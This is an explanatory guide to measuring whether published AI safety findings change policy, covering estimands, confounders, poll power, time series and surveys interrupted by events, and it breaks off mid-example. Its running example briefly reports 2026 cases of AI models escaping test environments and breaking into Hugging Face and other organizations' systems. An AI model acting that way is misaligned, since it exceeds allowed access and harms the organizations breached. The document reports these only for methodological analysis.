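# How to measure whether publicized AI safety findings change policy

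## What would count as a policy effect of a published AI safety finding?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and what might prevent it. The companies that build the systems, government institutes and universities publish its results, such as a measurement of how well a model can break into a computer network or an estimate of how often a safeguard fails. A finding is any published result about how safe an AI system is or how well a safety method works.

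Lawmakers sometimes act soon after an AI safety finding makes the news, but the timing alone doesn't show that the finding caused them to act. Media coverage, public opinion and legislation on AI also change for other reasons, so lawmakers might have acted the same way without the finding. Political scientists and statisticians have several methods for telling these cases apart, all of which require specifying which outcome the finding may have affected and what that outcome is compared with.

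### From publication to enforcement

There are many steps between a finding and a change in the law. A laboratory publishes a result. Journalists cover it, some of the public hears about it, and some of those people change their views on AI. Legislators notice the result or the voters who are upset about it, and their staff draft bills. A legislature enacts one of the bills, which an agency may or may not enforce.

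A finding can have a large effect at one link between publication and policy and none at the next, partly because effects can shrink along the way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that news coverage makes 20% of adults newly aware of a finding, and that awareness makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to support mandatory testing of AI models. Overall support then rises by 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 points, which a legislator would probably not notice in the polls. Different people also control each link. An editor decides whether the finding is news, and a committee chair decides whether it deserves a hearing.

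Recent AI safety findings have stalled at different points between publication and policy change. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state hacking group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful intrusions. The story reached front pages, but according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on why some AI events move policymakers and others don't, Washington's largest response was one congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. The finding got legislators' attention but went no further. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, for its Claude Mythos Preview model. An account of the model escaping its test environment appeared deep in the 244-page document,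 and hardly anyone covered it.

The links also don't have to come in order. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted that its models had hacked another company. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. Legislators and prosecutors read the news themselves and can act without waiting for a poll, so polls alone can't establish or rule out a policy effect.

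Policy can take forms other than statutes. President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety in September 2026. Congress had no part in the commitments, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the text had no penalties or enforcement mechanism. Yet *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December a White House body, the SI Force, had set a deadline of 31 December for developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors. It also counted three serious bills on such models, all of which would let the government block dangerous ones. By then, a study that counted bills would have found much more to measure than one that counted statutes.

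### Findings, incidents and warnings

Findings share the news with incidents, which are things that happened in the world, and warnings, which are people's judgements about what may happen. Both may change policy just as well as findings do.

A finding and an incident from July 2026 concern nearly the same subject. The finding came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among others, and OpenAI (2026) cited the result as evidence that such models can increasingly sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. The incident happened during an internal test of hacking ability, when GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An example of a warning is the 1 in 4 chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief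 executive, gave in 2025 to AI's future going "really, really badly", a figure that AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) repeats. The number is Amodei's informed opinion rather than the result of an experiment.

Incidents, findings and warnings are easy to define separately, but a single document can mix them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real systems, at three organizations in all. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classes the case as an incident because a malfunction led directly to unauthorized access. The review's count of six in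 141,006 runs, however, is a finding. A headline could fairly report either that Claude hacked three organizations or that it did so in about one run in 23,500. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which presented the results of that company's own investigation in August, also included a warning, calling the breach a "warning shot" for the world, which is a judgement about the results.

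A researcher who credits the whole response to "the report" will therefore mix the three. They may also work together. OpenAI wrote in July that the breach implied that capabilities AISI had measured in theory apply in practice. If legislators agreed, the AISI finding had more influence after the incident than it could have had alone, and no single number describes the finding's own effect.

### Compared with what?

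Statisticians write the effect of an event as a difference between two potential outcomes. Let Y be some outcome, such as the number of speeches in Congress about AI safety in September. Y(1) is its value in the world where the finding came out, and Y(0) is its value in the same month of an otherwise identical world where it did not. The effect is

Y(1) − Y(0).

Researchers can't observe Y(0), the counterfactual outcome, so they estimate it from the same outcome at an earlier time, from people who happened not to hear the news, or from people randomly assigned to read something else. If they randomly assign a few thousand people, they can estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0), but a single Congress gives them nothing to average over.

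The most common substitute for Y(0) is the recent past. Call the period before the finding 1 and the period after it 2. The before-and-after comparison then splits into two parts:

Y₂(1) − Y₁(0) = [Y₂(1) − Y₂(0)] + [Y₂(0) − Y₁(0)].

The first bracket is the effect. The second is the background trend, the change that would have happened anyway. If members of Congress gave 40 speeches on AI safety in June and 70 in September, and would have reached 60 without the finding, then the raw comparison gives 30 and the effect is 10. (These numbers are invented too.)

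Once the comparison is explicit, researchers can define the estimand, the exact quantity they are trying to measure. It specifies whose response is measured, to what, compared with what, and over what period. An example is "How many more members of the House mentioned AI containment in the 30 days after 26 August than would have done so had the investigators kept their report private?" The question "Did the August report change policy?" isn't an estimand because it doesn't specify whose response, the comparison, or the period.

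People who ask whether a finding had an effect usually have one of three estimands in mind, and often slide between them. The existence effect compares the world with the finding, and whatever publicity it happened to get, to a world without it. The publicity effect holds the finding fixed and compares wide coverage to little. The reading effect concerns one person: what she thinks after reading about the finding against what she would have thought had she read something else, with the rest of the world unchanged. If f marks whether the finding exists and p whether it gets wide publicity, then for a finding that became famous

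Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)].

The left side is the existence effect. On the right, the first bracket is the publicity effect, and the second is the effect the finding would have had without publicity, through a briefing to officials or a change in the company's own practice. This second effect can matter. For example, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its reviewers first saw signs of trouble and a week before the public knew.

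The reading effect isn't part of that sum. It can be large even if the finding changes nothing because almost nobody reads it. It can also be zero for a finding with a real publicity effect, since a senator who learned nothing new may still call a hearing because reporters keep asking about it. Experiments that show people a real finding estimate the reading effect, and inferring an effect on Congress from them takes a further argument.

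The existence effect is easy to overestimate because much of the same information might have become public without the finding. Hugging Face had announced the July breach before OpenAI published its post, so without that post the public would still have known of the hack but not, at least for a time, who the hacker was. By contrast, the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so without Anthropic's review, probably nobody would have heard of those break-ins for a good while.

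### July to October 2026

The events of that summer and autumn make a convenient running example, because the dates are firm and the policy response was visible. In order:

- **16 July.** In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) the company announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its production infrastructure over a weekend. It did not know which model was behind the attack.
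- **21 July.** OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was its own models. OpenAI gave the same date again in August, and Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, confirms it independently. Inside the company, staff had made the connection on 20 July, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was still covering the breach as Hugging Face's story.
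- **30 July.** Anthropic published its review.
- **3 August.** The House subcommittee and the attorneys general sent their letters. Three days later Meta disclosed a hacking case involving one of its models.
- **26 August.** OpenAI published its full technical report. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study the safety of AI systems, published their own investigation of how the models had behaved.
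- **12 September.** Amodei called for slowing the advance of AI in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By 14 September Senate negotiators had a draft that would place a duty of care on AI firms, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- **29 September.** Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves.
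- **29 October.** The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had linked a close associate of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Chinese intelligence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the bipartisan push for tighter controls on AI chip exports that followed.

The accord's wording is some evidence that the disclosures produced it. The accord says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects that clause to the disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It's hard to see why anybody would have written the clause in May, before the July events. But nobody knows whether the White House would have gathered the same executives around a similar text if those events hadn't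 happened.

### What else could have moved policy

A confounder is anything that influences the outcome and is also associated with the finding or its date, so in a simple comparison its effect looks like an effect of the finding. The list above contains at least five kinds of confounder.

AI policy activity was already rising steeply before July. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, records an executive order of 2 June that made AI-enabled cyber defence a priority and set up classified benchmarking of AI models. In the same month, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill on frontier models, the most advanced systems (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), and Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly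 for the technology. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Some of those bills would have existed without the Hugging Face incident. The trend is also unlikely to be linear, because a congressional election is due on 3 November and candidates are looking for issues to raise.

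That election complicates any study with a long window. Democrats won both chambers and intend to legislate on AI, so a researcher may want to treat the change of majority as a rival cause and adjust for it. But if the summer's disclosures won votes for the party that favours regulation, the election is one of the ways the findings affected policy, and adjusting for it removes part of their effect. It isn't clear how much. More than half of the voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a major factor in their choice, but voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, and Crowell & Moring ties opposition to data centers to electricity, water and cost, which have little to do with models escaping from tests.

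Events are bundled when they happen so close together that their dates can't separate their effects. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July and Anthropic on 30 July, and the letters followed on 3 August. A monthly poll would show at most one jump. Even daily data couldn't separate the effects of what the company and its outside investigators published together on 26 August. Anthropic began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, so the full effect of OpenAI's disclosure includes any effect of Anthropic's. The content of documents can sometimes help separate effects. Both letters of 3 August concerned OpenAI, which suggests that its case, not Anthropic's, prompted them.

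Anticipation is a less visible problem, and it can make a finding's measured effect too small. On 21 July OpenAI promised a technical report. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July other AI executives were publicly demanding details and the company had repeated the promise. On 29 July OpenAI named METR and Redwood as outside assessors. Anyone in Washington who followed the subject therefore knew for a month that the reports were coming and roughly what they would be about. If these people had already adjusted their views by 25 August, the "before" period already includes part of the effect, and comparing the periods before and after 26 August will understate it. This is one reason researchers prefer to study events that nobody saw coming.

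Publishers choose when to release findings, and they may have an interest in policy. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. The bill builds on a framework the company published in June and would override some state laws, which gives Anthropic a reason to care about when its findings appear. If publishers wait until a committee is ready to act, action will follow publication even where the finding adds nothing. The dates of the July review suggest a more ordinary explanation for its timing, since Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, notified its evaluation partner and began contacting the organizations on the 27th, and published on the 30th. Politics can also influence publication. The subcommittee had already asked for a briefing by the time OpenAI released its August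 report.

Selection may be the worst of the five problems, because it happens before the research begins: people study the findings and incidents that became famous. Digital Spirits lists others from the preceding months that did not. An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and took hundreds of millions of records. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described what it considered the first ransomware operator to run on AI from end to end, and only a few specialist outlets noticed. Those were incidents, but the Mythos Preview escape in April was a test result, and it also got little attention. Digital Spirits suggests that the July cases may have become famous because the laboratories, which have authority, stressed their importance. That would be a publicity effect. But it adds in a footnote that OpenAI's case was also more serious than Anthropic's, since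 OpenAI's model developed an exploit for a zero-day, a software flaw that nobody had known about. If seriousness brings both coverage and political action, comparing famous cases with obscure ones will overstate the effect of coverage.

### Focusing events

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studied the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills in the 1990s, described a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to greater future harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Such an event draws attention to a problem and gives organized groups something to mobilize around. The results depend a good deal on whether those groups exist and how well they use the attention.

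The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's description of what catches attention fairly well, but most findings don't. A model's score on a test of hacking ability rises gradually over months, specialists know about it long before legislators do, and nobody has lost anything yet. If Birkland is right, incidents should attract much more attention than findings on the same subject, and the silence around the Mythos Preview system card is consistent with that.

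As an explanation of policy, though, the idea of a focusing event assumes the link that a study of policy effects has to test. Calling July 2026 a focusing event presumes that the breach raised attention. The usual evidence is that attention rose afterwards, but that before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the breach's effect from the existing trend. People also tend to apply the label only after an event has drawn attention, so events that drew none are never counted. Birkland saw this difficulty and wrote of *potential* focusing events, which an analyst can identify by their characteristics before looking at what followed. On that approach, the Mexican hack and the Sysdig case belong in the data alongside the OpenAI breach, as potential focusing events that led to very little.

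The theory's proponents also disagree about what the event contributes. Proposals often already exist when it happens, as Obernolte's bill and Anthropic's framework did in June. One view is that the breach only sped up rules that were already coming. In that case Y(1) − Y(0), measured on laws in force, would be large for some months, then shrink towards zero as Congress would have passed the same rules without the breach. The other view is that without the breach those drafts would have died in committee, as most drafts do, so the gap would last. A study that stops measuring at the end of 2026 can't distinguish between these views.

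## Can polls taken before and after a finding show its effect?

Pollsters have asked Americans some questions about AI repeatedly since 2021, so public opinion is one of the easier outcomes to compare before and after a finding. The simplest method is to subtract the result of the last poll before the finding from that of the first poll after it. The difference also includes the background trend, any events bundled with the finding, and sampling error, which is chance variation in who answers. At the usual poll size, sampling error is enough to hide most of the effects a finding could plausibly have.

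### From 36% to 39%

In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll with 1,277 respondents, 39% of American adults said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The August figure probably comes from the political survey that Ipsos (2026) ran for Reuters on 21–24 August, which had 1,215 respondents.

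If both were simple random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√[0.36 × 0.64 / 1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277] = 0.019,

or 1.9 points. The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.9, which runs from about −0.8 to +6.8. So the share may have risen by nearly 7 points or fallen slightly. "Highest since March" doesn't add much. If Ipsos asked the question every month and opinion never moved at all, September would still have come out highest of the seven waves about one time in seven.

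Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. If the true rise was 3 points, two polls of this size had only about a one in three chance of producing a statistically significant difference. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people needed in each wave is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

which for 36% and 39% gives about 4,100. With the samples Ipsos actually had, the smallest change it could reliably detect was 5.4 points. The invented example in the previous section, where news coverage reached 20% of adults and moved one in ten of them, produced a 2-point change, and detecting that takes about 9,100 people per wave. Samples of over 4,000 do exist. Reuters and Ipsos had 4,446 respondents for a survey in August 2025, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*.

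These are best cases, because real polls aren't simple random samples. Pollsters weight their respondents, counting some more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, and this reduces precision. The design effect is the factor by which it increases the variance, and can be calculated from a published margin of error. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of ±2.9 points for an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, where a simple random sample would have had ±2.1. The design effect is therefore (2.9/2.1)², or about 1.9, and the poll is about as precise as Ipsos's August poll of 1,215 people, which had the same margin. Ipsos's design effect was only about 1.06, so the interval above hardly changes. With AP-NORC's design effect, the 4,100 people per wave would become about 7,800.

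Even if the 3-point difference were real, the polls couldn't separate the effect of the reports that OpenAI, METR and Redwood published on the Hugging Face breach from the effect of other events. The August interviews ended two days before those reports came out, but Ipsos didn't finish the next wave until 20 September. By then an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public over the risk of human extinction, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and senators had a draft bill. In the September poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and those calls were warnings rather than findings. The comparison also can't show the effect of the July disclosures, because the August respondents had already had a month to hear about them.

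Quinnipiac University's polls do span July. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described as little changed. If the September sample was as large as March's 1,397, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −5.7 to +1.7 points, and a design effect like AP-NORC's would raise the upper end to about +3. This is some evidence that the events between March and September, taken together, did not greatly increase alarm, at least on this question.

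### Interrupted time series

Two polls can't distinguish a jump from a trend that was already under way. With more polls, a researcher can estimate the trend and ask whether the outcome departed from it. This is an interrupted time series, and the usual equation is

Y = a + b·time + c·after + d·(time since event)·after + error,

where "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on.

- a is the level of the outcome when the series starts.
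- b is the slope before the event, such as half a point a month.
- c is the immediate jump at the event.
- d is the change in slope afterwards.

The counterfactual continues the pre-event line, a + b·time, so the estimated effect k months after the event is c + d·k. For example, if c is 4 and d is −1, the event raised concern by 4 points immediately, and the effect was gone four months later. This method removes any steady background trend, but it assumes that the pre-event line would have continued without the finding.

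That assumption is a poor one for AI, where interest has tended to accelerate. Suppose concern starts at 30% and, with no events to influence it, has risen by 0.05 × m² points after m months. It is 37.2% in month 12 and 39.8% in month 14. A laboratory publishes a finding just before month 12, and the finding has no effect. A researcher fits one straight line to the twelve months before publication and another to the three months after. The first line predicts 35.7% for month 12, so the equation gives a jump of 1.5 points and a slope that is steeper by 0.75 points a month. By month 14 the estimated effect is 3 points, as large as the rise Reuters and Ipsos reported, and all of it comes from fitting a straight line to a curve.

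The researcher could add a squared term to the equation. That helps if the trend is quadratic, but nobody knows its shape, and curves that fit the earlier months equally well can give very different predictions for the later ones. A comparison series is often a better safeguard. The researcher picks an outcome that the background trend affects and the finding doesn't, then looks for a jump in the original series but not in the comparison. Attitudes to data centers are an obvious candidate, since *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that they have been growing more negative since January. But they are an imperfect one, because people alarmed by an escaped model may well turn against data centers too.

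Another problem is autocorrelation, which means that the error in one period resembles the error in the one before. If a wave of layoffs raises concern about AI in June, concern will probably still be high in July and August, and the regression will treat the three high readings as independent evidence even though they have one cause. This makes the standard errors too small. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months, the variance of an average over many months is about (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times what the ordinary formula gives, so a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one about 26% of the time. Statistical corrections exist, but they rely on estimating the correlation from the series itself, and in a short series that estimate tends to be too low.

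Reuters and Ipsos had at most seven monthly readings by September, six from before the August reports and one from after. With only one reading after the event, a researcher can't estimate c and d separately.

### Joining polls from different companies

American pollsters together asked about AI in most months of 2026, but pooling their polls would not reliably show a finding's effect, because the differences between pollsters are much larger than the effects in question.

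In October ABC News and the Washington Post also polled through Ipsos. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% that it was good. The 57% isn't comparable with the 39% in September's Reuters poll, because half of the Reuters respondents were unsure or didn't answer, while the ABC interviews left almost nobody undecided. Treating the two polls as one series would show concern jumping by 18 points in three weeks, more than ten standard errors, shortly after the White House accord. With almost nobody undecided, both answers had larger shares in the ABC poll, and "good" gained more than "bad". The ratio of negative to positive answers was 3.5 to 1 for Reuters and 1.4 to 1 for ABC, so one series can't be converted into the other by adding a constant, either.

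Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls with random samples and found that many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one (37% did in Pew's latest survey). More people were negative than positive in all five polls, so wording affects the size of the lead much more than which side is ahead. But measuring a finding's effect depends on the size of the lead.

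In one June survey, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution in deploying AI, asked voters about federal oversight in eight ways (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Support was highest, at 78%, when voters had to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, and lowest, at 59%, when the question was about federal national-security tests of top models. The questions propose somewhat different policies, so wording doesn't explain all of the 19-point range. The survey's question about local data centers isolates the effect of wording better because the proposed ban stayed the same. Support for it fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centers with no AI rules to data centers with guardrails.

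Pollsters also differ in ways unrelated to the question. These differences produce a consistent gap between companies' results, which statisticians call a house effect. Some of it comes from how companies recruit respondents. Ipsos recruits its KnowledgePanel by mailing randomly selected addresses, and gives households without internet access a device, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Anyone can join an opt-in panel, and some members answer carelessly or dishonestly. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% on Pew's randomly recruited panel. The interview method also matters. Quinnipiac's respondents talk to a person on the phone, and people may give a stranger a more respectable answer than they would type into a web form.

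Even polls by the same organization may not be comparable over time. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 62% of voters in a July 2023 AI Policy Institute poll were concerned about AI and 21% were excited. In the institute's June 2026 poll, the figures were 56% and 18%. The 6-point fall in concern is about two standard errors, even if both polls had the large design effect of the later one, and a researcher could claim that three years of safety research had made voters complacent. But the 2023 poll sampled voters through YouGov, while the 2026 poll sampled likely voters through Cint, an exchange for opt-in panels. Pew's trend has a smaller break, because its 2021 question included a definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", which Pew later dropped.

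If a house effect stays constant, subtracting one pollster's earlier result from its own later result removes it. That's why the before and after polls should come from the same company and use the same words. Researchers who combine election polls estimate each company's house effect from polls taken at the same time, but those companies all ask more or less the same question about the same vote. The main American series on AI don't:

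| Series | Question | Fieldwork | Sample | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Is AI's impact on society negative or positive? | Since March 2026, latest September | 1,277 adults, online | News agency |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Is AI good or bad for society? | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults, random-recruit panel | News outlets |
| AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast? | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, random-recruit panel | News agency and research institute |
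| Quinnipiac | Will AI do more harm or good in daily life? | March and September 2026 | 1,397 adults in March, phone | University |
| AI Policy Institute | More excited or more concerned? | July 2023 and June 2026 | About 1,000 voters, online | Advocacy think tank |
| Gallup | Is AI's effect good, bad or neither? | Latest 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 adults, random-recruit panel | With Bentley University |
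| Pew | More excited or more concerned? | Since November 2021, latest June 2026 | 3,488 adults, random-recruit panel | Nonprofit research center |

Only Reuters and Ipsos poll at close to monthly intervals. Publication dates can also mislead. Pew published its latest result on 16 September, after all the summer's disclosures, but it had interviewed people on 22–28 June, before any of them. A researcher who went by the publication date would wrongly count it as an "after" poll.

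The polls since October haven't filled the gaps. Besides the ABC poll, there is YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), which was conducted on 5 November, two days after the congressional election, and concerned AI's future effects, not its present ones. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, does have a baseline: 66% wanted more regulation in October, up from 60% in December 2025. If each wave had about 1,000 people, the rise is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably not just chance. But the two polls were ten months apart, and the rise could have happened at any time between them.

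### When most people already agree

In the 2023 poll that Axios reported, 72% of voters wanted to slow down AI development and 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate it. Fewer voters, 56%, supported a federal agency to regulate AI, but only 14% opposed one. The poll came three years before the Hugging Face breach, and before most of the findings that a study of this kind would look at. By September 2026, 86% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 91% said it was important to set up guardrails for AI.

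When nearly everyone already agrees on a poll question, a finding can't raise support much, because few people are left to persuade. Suppose a finding wins over one in ten of those who don't yet support a rule. If support starts at 40%, it rises by 6 points, which a poll can detect with about 1,100 people per wave. If support starts at 86%, it rises by only 1.4 points, and detecting that takes about 9,200 people per wave. So an unchanged result on a question like Quinnipiac's is weak evidence that a finding persuaded nobody. Support has much more room to fall, so polls on these questions could detect a complacency effect much more easily than an alarm effect.

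Opinions about AI do change when there are enough people left to persuade. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reported that opposition rose by 12 points between spring and early summer, while the share saying government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. That share may have stayed flat because many of the people open to that view already held it, or just because the news that spring was about data centers.

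Pollsters can avoid the ceiling by measuring intensity or by making people choose. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 38% were very concerned, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The share of people who call AI the country's most important problem has even more room to grow. When Ipsos asked that question in August, its published categories didn't include AI, so anyone who named it was presumably among the 7% under "other". This measure may also be closer to what legislators care about, since voters who support a rule but never think about it won't punish anyone for blocking it. Pollsters have to ask these questions before the finding comes out, or there is no baseline.

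### Monthly and weekly polls

Suppose a pollster asked the same question of about 1,250 people every month for a year before a finding and a year after it. With a straight trend and no autocorrelation, an interrupted time series could reliably detect a jump of about 3.2 points. That would show that opinion shifted around a certain month and stayed shifted, but not much more. It would also require two years in which nothing else changed the trend, which is very unlikely in AI.

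Weekly polls of the same size could detect nearly as small a jump in much less time. Eight weeks of polling on each side of the event could detect a jump of about 3.9 points, using 20,000 interviews instead of 30,000. The shorter period also gives a trend less time to curve and leaves less time for other events to affect opinion.

Weekly polls would also detect effects that don't last. If a finding raises concern by 6 points and the effect halves every week, a monthly poll taken two weeks later would show a rise of 1.5 points, and one taken after four weeks would show 0.4. An analyst with only monthly data might conclude that the finding did nothing, while weekly data would show the rise and fall.

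Weekly polls can't cheaply separate events that are close together. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and Anthropic's on 30 July were nine days apart, so only one or two weekly waves fit between them. The same arithmetic applies to comparing one wave with the next as to comparing August with September. With 1,250 people a week, the difference between the two disclosures would have to be more than 5 points to be detected reliably.

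## What if a survey was already under way when the finding came out?

Interviewing for a large survey can take weeks or months, so news sometimes breaks partway through. People who answered before the news can then serve as a control group for those who answered after it. Both groups got the same questions from the same pollster, which removes the house effect, and they may have answered only days apart. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández named this method in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* and reviewed 44 studies that had used it, on subjects such as terrorist attacks, protests and political scandals.

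The estimate is the average answer after the event minus the average answer before it. The event has to be unexpected, because people who see it coming may change their answers beforehand or put off an online questionnaire until it has happened.

### What the design assumes

Comparing answers from before and after the finding is fair only if the date people answer is unrelated to what they would say. Muñoz and colleagues call this ignorability. It would hold if a pollster phoned random numbers every day and everyone picked up. Real surveys reach retired and unemployed people early, because they are often at home, and busy people late, after several attempts. In the 2014 round of the European Social Survey, people who took more attempts to reach answered significantly later in 18 of 21 countries. In France, each extra attempt was associated with an interview about eight days later. If young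 people with jobs worry more about AI than retired people do, measured concern will rise during such a survey whether or not anyone publishes a finding.

The design also assumes that only the event made answers differ between the two periods, which the same researchers call excludability. Background trends violate this assumption, and so do events that happen together, such as the 2016 terrorist attack in Nice and the Bastille Day celebrations. Reactions to the event are a milder problem. If a company publishes an alarming finding and senators denounce the company that afternoon, the design estimates the joint effect of the finding and the denunciation. A researcher may want that estimate, but it may not apply to the next finding.

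Some people who answer afterwards won't have heard the news. The difference between those who answered before and after it is therefore an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the average effect of having had the chance to hear. It is smaller than the effect on those who did hear, and for most AI safety findings it would be much smaller.

### The Charlie Hebdo study

On 7 January 2015, gunmen killed twelve people in an attack on the French satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo. The European Social Survey was interviewing people in France from 31 October 2014 to 3 March 2015, and Muñoz and colleagues used its data to test whether the attack made people more satisfied with their government, as threats to a country often do. They left out everyone who answered on the day of the attack. Among the remaining 1,867 respondents, satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.88 points higher after the attack,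 almost half a standard deviation.

But the people who answered after the attack were younger, better educated and harder to reach, and fewer of them supported the governing party. The researchers therefore kept only the 310 people who answered within 20 days of the attack. This removed most of the differences, but also five-sixths of the sample. They then weighted the earlier respondents to resemble the later ones, compared people within the same region, and found a rise of 1.07 points. The adjustment made the effect larger, which is reassuring because the later group contained fewer government supporters.

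The sample of 310 people was large enough to detect a change of a third of a standard deviation, or about 17 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly. A massacre that dominated the French news for weeks can have an effect of that size, but it's hard to imagine an AI safety finding that would.

Weighting and a narrower window are two of the checks that the researchers recommend. Their review counted how many of the 44 earlier studies had done each one:

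| Check | Question it answers | Studies (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for respondents' characteristics | Does the effect remain once the two groups are alike? | 40 |
| Balance test | Did different kinds of people answer before and after? | 33 |
| Narrower window | Does the effect remain among people who answered close to the event? | 17 |
| Unrelated outcomes | Did answers change on questions that the event shouldn't affect? | 13 |
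| Earlier trend | Were answers already changing before the event? | 11 |
| Other surveys or places | Is there an "effect" on the same date in another year, or where the event had no influence? | 9 |
| Non-response | Did more people refuse to take part, or skip the question? | 8 |
| Placebo date | Is there an "effect" on a date before the event? | 6 |
| Sign of awareness | Did more people name the related problem as important? | 6 |

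Most studies adjusted for observed differences. Few tested for an effect where there should be none, although such a test can reveal unmeasured differences.

Researchers also have to be careful about what they adjust for, because everyone in the later group answered every question after the finding came out. They can safely adjust for age and region. But adjusting for respondents' general worry about technology might remove part of the effect, since the finding could have caused some of that worry.

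### When interviewers move from region to region

Stecher (2026), in *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, examined a case where the standard repairs failed. On 2 April 2015 the militant group Al-Shabaab killed 148 people at Garissa University College in Kenya, and said it was retaliating for Kenya's military presence in Somalia. From 28 March to 7 April, Ipsos was surveying people face to face about their support for that military mission. Support was 52.6% before the attack and 48.0% after, a fall of 4.7 points before rounding, which chance could explain (p = 0.15).

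But the interviewers were travelling, so they surveyed different parts of the country before and after the attack. The Luhya share of the sample fell from 18% before the attack to 4% after it, while the Kamba share rose from 3% to 21%. Ethnicity strongly predicts how Kenyans vote, so this change in the sample could shift measured support for the mission even if nobody changed their mind.

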